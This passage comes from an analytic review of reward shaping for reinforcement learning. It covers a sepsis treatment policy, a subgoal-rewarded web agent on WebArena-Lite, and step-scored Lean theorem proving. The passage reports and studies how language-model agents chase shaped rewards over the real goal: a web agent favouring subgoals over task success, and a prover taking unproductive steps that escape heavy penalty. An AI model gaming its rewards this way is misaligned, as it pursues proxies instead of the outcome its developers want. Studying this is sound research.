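Even a perfect scoring function would not solve the problem of matching old records to a new policy. Among surviving sepsis patients, medR's policy chose the same combination of fluid and vasopressor levels as the clinicians in about 28% of hours. If matches were independent from hour to hour, only about three in a million stays would match for ten hours in a row. A few unusual patients can therefore dominate the estimate. Clinicians also respond to things that aren't in the records. They tend to treat sicker patients more heavily, which can make a strong treatment look harmful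 when it was necessary.

Xu and colleagues count agreement with clinicians whose patients survived as further evidence of a policy's quality. This fits poorly with the claim of a large improvement over clinicians, since a policy can improve on their decisions only where it disagrees with them. medR's policies also tended to give lower doses than those trained with handwritten rewards. It is impossible to tell from the records whether the lower doses would spare patients unnecessary treatment or deny them treatment they need. Xu and colleagues say that a prospective study and human oversight are essential before any clinical use.

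The experiments also do not test the argument about invariance, which would require a comparison with an exact potential added to the survival reward. A second useful comparison would include the cost of treatment in the base reward, alongside survival, and use the health scores only as an exact potential. This would add the missing goal and keep the guarantee for the corrected reward.

### A web agent rewarded for subgoals

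Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) train a language model to complete tasks on websites, such as creating a project and adding members to it, in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. The base reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They say that exact potential-based shaping is "rarely tractable" in large environments because the true potentials are unknown. An inaccurate potential will probably help less, but that is no reason to give up invariance, which holds for any fixed potential.

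In place of the true potential, they use a learned estimate of progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro divides each task into subgoals and checks which ones the agent has completed. Suppose a successful run completes the first of three subgoals at step 2 and the second at step 4, and ends at step 9. Progress then rises evenly from 0 to 0.33, from 0.33 to 0.67 and from 0.67 to 1 over these three stretches. A network P learns to predict such values from the instruction, the current page and the agent's earlier actions. The agent receives the extra reward

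α[P(s′) − P(s)],

which leaves out the discount factor of 0.9. The paper does not explain this choice, but with the exact formula, good steps late in a run would earn a negative reward, as on the open grid. A step from 0.80 to 0.87, for example, would earn about −0.02 before multiplying by α.

The share of completed subgoals distinguished successful runs from failures fairly well, but about 40% of successful runs had not completed every subgoal. An agent that always followed the list of subgoals would therefore miss some valid routes.

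The trained agent completed 43.0% of the 165 tasks in the WebArena-Lite benchmark. The same base model completed 35.1% when trained with WebRL, an earlier method, and about 35% when trained with the new method without the progress estimate. Compared with WebRL, the success rate rose from 43.3% to 56.7% on the software site GitLab but stayed at 30.8% on map tasks.

Wang and colleagues also provide the most direct check for over-rewarding in the three projects, by varying the weight α:

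| Weight α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30.9% | 31.5% | 36.4% | 28.5% | 25.5% |

With the two highest weights, the agent did worse than without shaping. Wang and colleagues explain that it focused on subgoals at the expense of the task. The table shows that shaping biases the agent, which learns from the shaped rewards. Wang and colleagues argue elsewhere that it does not, because a separate network learns to predict only final success. They chose α = 0.3 from the results in the table. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 165, so the researchers may have tuned the weight on the test tasks.

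A small example shows how the preference can change. Suppose one strategy succeeds 20% of the time and completes three quarters of the subgoals when it fails, while another succeeds 40% of the time and completes none when it fails. Ignoring discounting, their expected returns are 0.2 + 0.8α and 0.4 + 0.4α, so the first strategy has the higher return once α exceeds 0.5, even though it succeeds half as often. An exact potential would cancel the reward for partial progress in failed runs.

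After training, the agent got stuck in about 21% of cases, compared with 25% for WebRL, but stopped with a wrong result in about 31%. All the trained agents tended to stop too readily, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to the base reward. The language model that judged success during training often checked whether the agent had reached the right page but not whether its answer was correct. Exact shaping would have preserved this fault, and rewarding subgoals did not correct it. For future work, Wang and colleagues suggest gradually withdrawing the subgoal rewards, much as PIES does with advice.

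### Checked steps in mathematical proofs

In theorem proving, the base reward needs no correction, because Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, either accepts a proof or rejects it. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, therefore have less to gain by giving up invariance than the designers of a hospital reward. They want a more frequent signal but can't calculate the ideal potential, the probability V that an unfinished proof will become a valid one. They use V as a "normative model" of what a good signal should look like.

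In this model, a proof can't recover from an error, so V rises with each valid step and drops to 0 at the first mistake. If four steps remain and each has an 80% chance of being valid, V is 0.41. It rises to 0.51 after one valid step and to 0.64 after two. With γ = 1, the shaping reward is about 0.10 for the first step, 0.13 for the second, and −0.64 for a mistake on the third.

In practice, the program uses fixed scores in place of these differences. Every step of a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the steps before the first error score −0.05, and the error and every step after it score −0.1. The program then subtracts from each score the success rate of a group of attempts at the same theorem. If two of four attempts succeed, the three scores become 0.5, −0.55 and −0.6.

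These scores keep the order that the model suggests, but valid steps in a failed proof now receive a penalty. The scores also depend on how the attempt ends, so the same opening steps can receive different scores in different attempts, which no fixed potential over unfinished proofs could produce. Kim and Yun show that the scores along a single proof can be written as differences in a potential, but that is true of any sequence of rewards when γ = 1. They explicitly disclaim any guarantee of optimality.

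They trained two language models with 7 billion parameters and gave them 64 attempts at each problem in two benchmarks:

| Model and benchmark | Before training | Final result only | Final result and steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, MiniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover, MiniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

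The step scores improved results in three of the four cases, by at most 1.3 percentage points over training on the final result alone. They required almost no extra computation, since Lean had to check the proofs anyway.

Kim and Yun also looked for signs that the models were collecting step scores without proving more theorems. Training STP-Lean on the step scores alone gave 56.8% on MiniF2F, about the same as no further training, so training still needed to use the final result. Every step of a successful proof receives a positive score, which could encourage a model to add needless steps, but the average proof length stayed stable.

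They did find a gap in the scoring. In one failed proof of a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, the model inserted nine pairs of numbers into an equation, simplified the results and then called a tool that could not handle the unknown function. The tool call received the error penalty, but the earlier steps, which had not advanced the proof, received only the smaller penalty for valid steps. The idealized V has the same weakness, because in Kim and Yun's model it never falls after a valid step, even if the step brings the proof no closer to completion.
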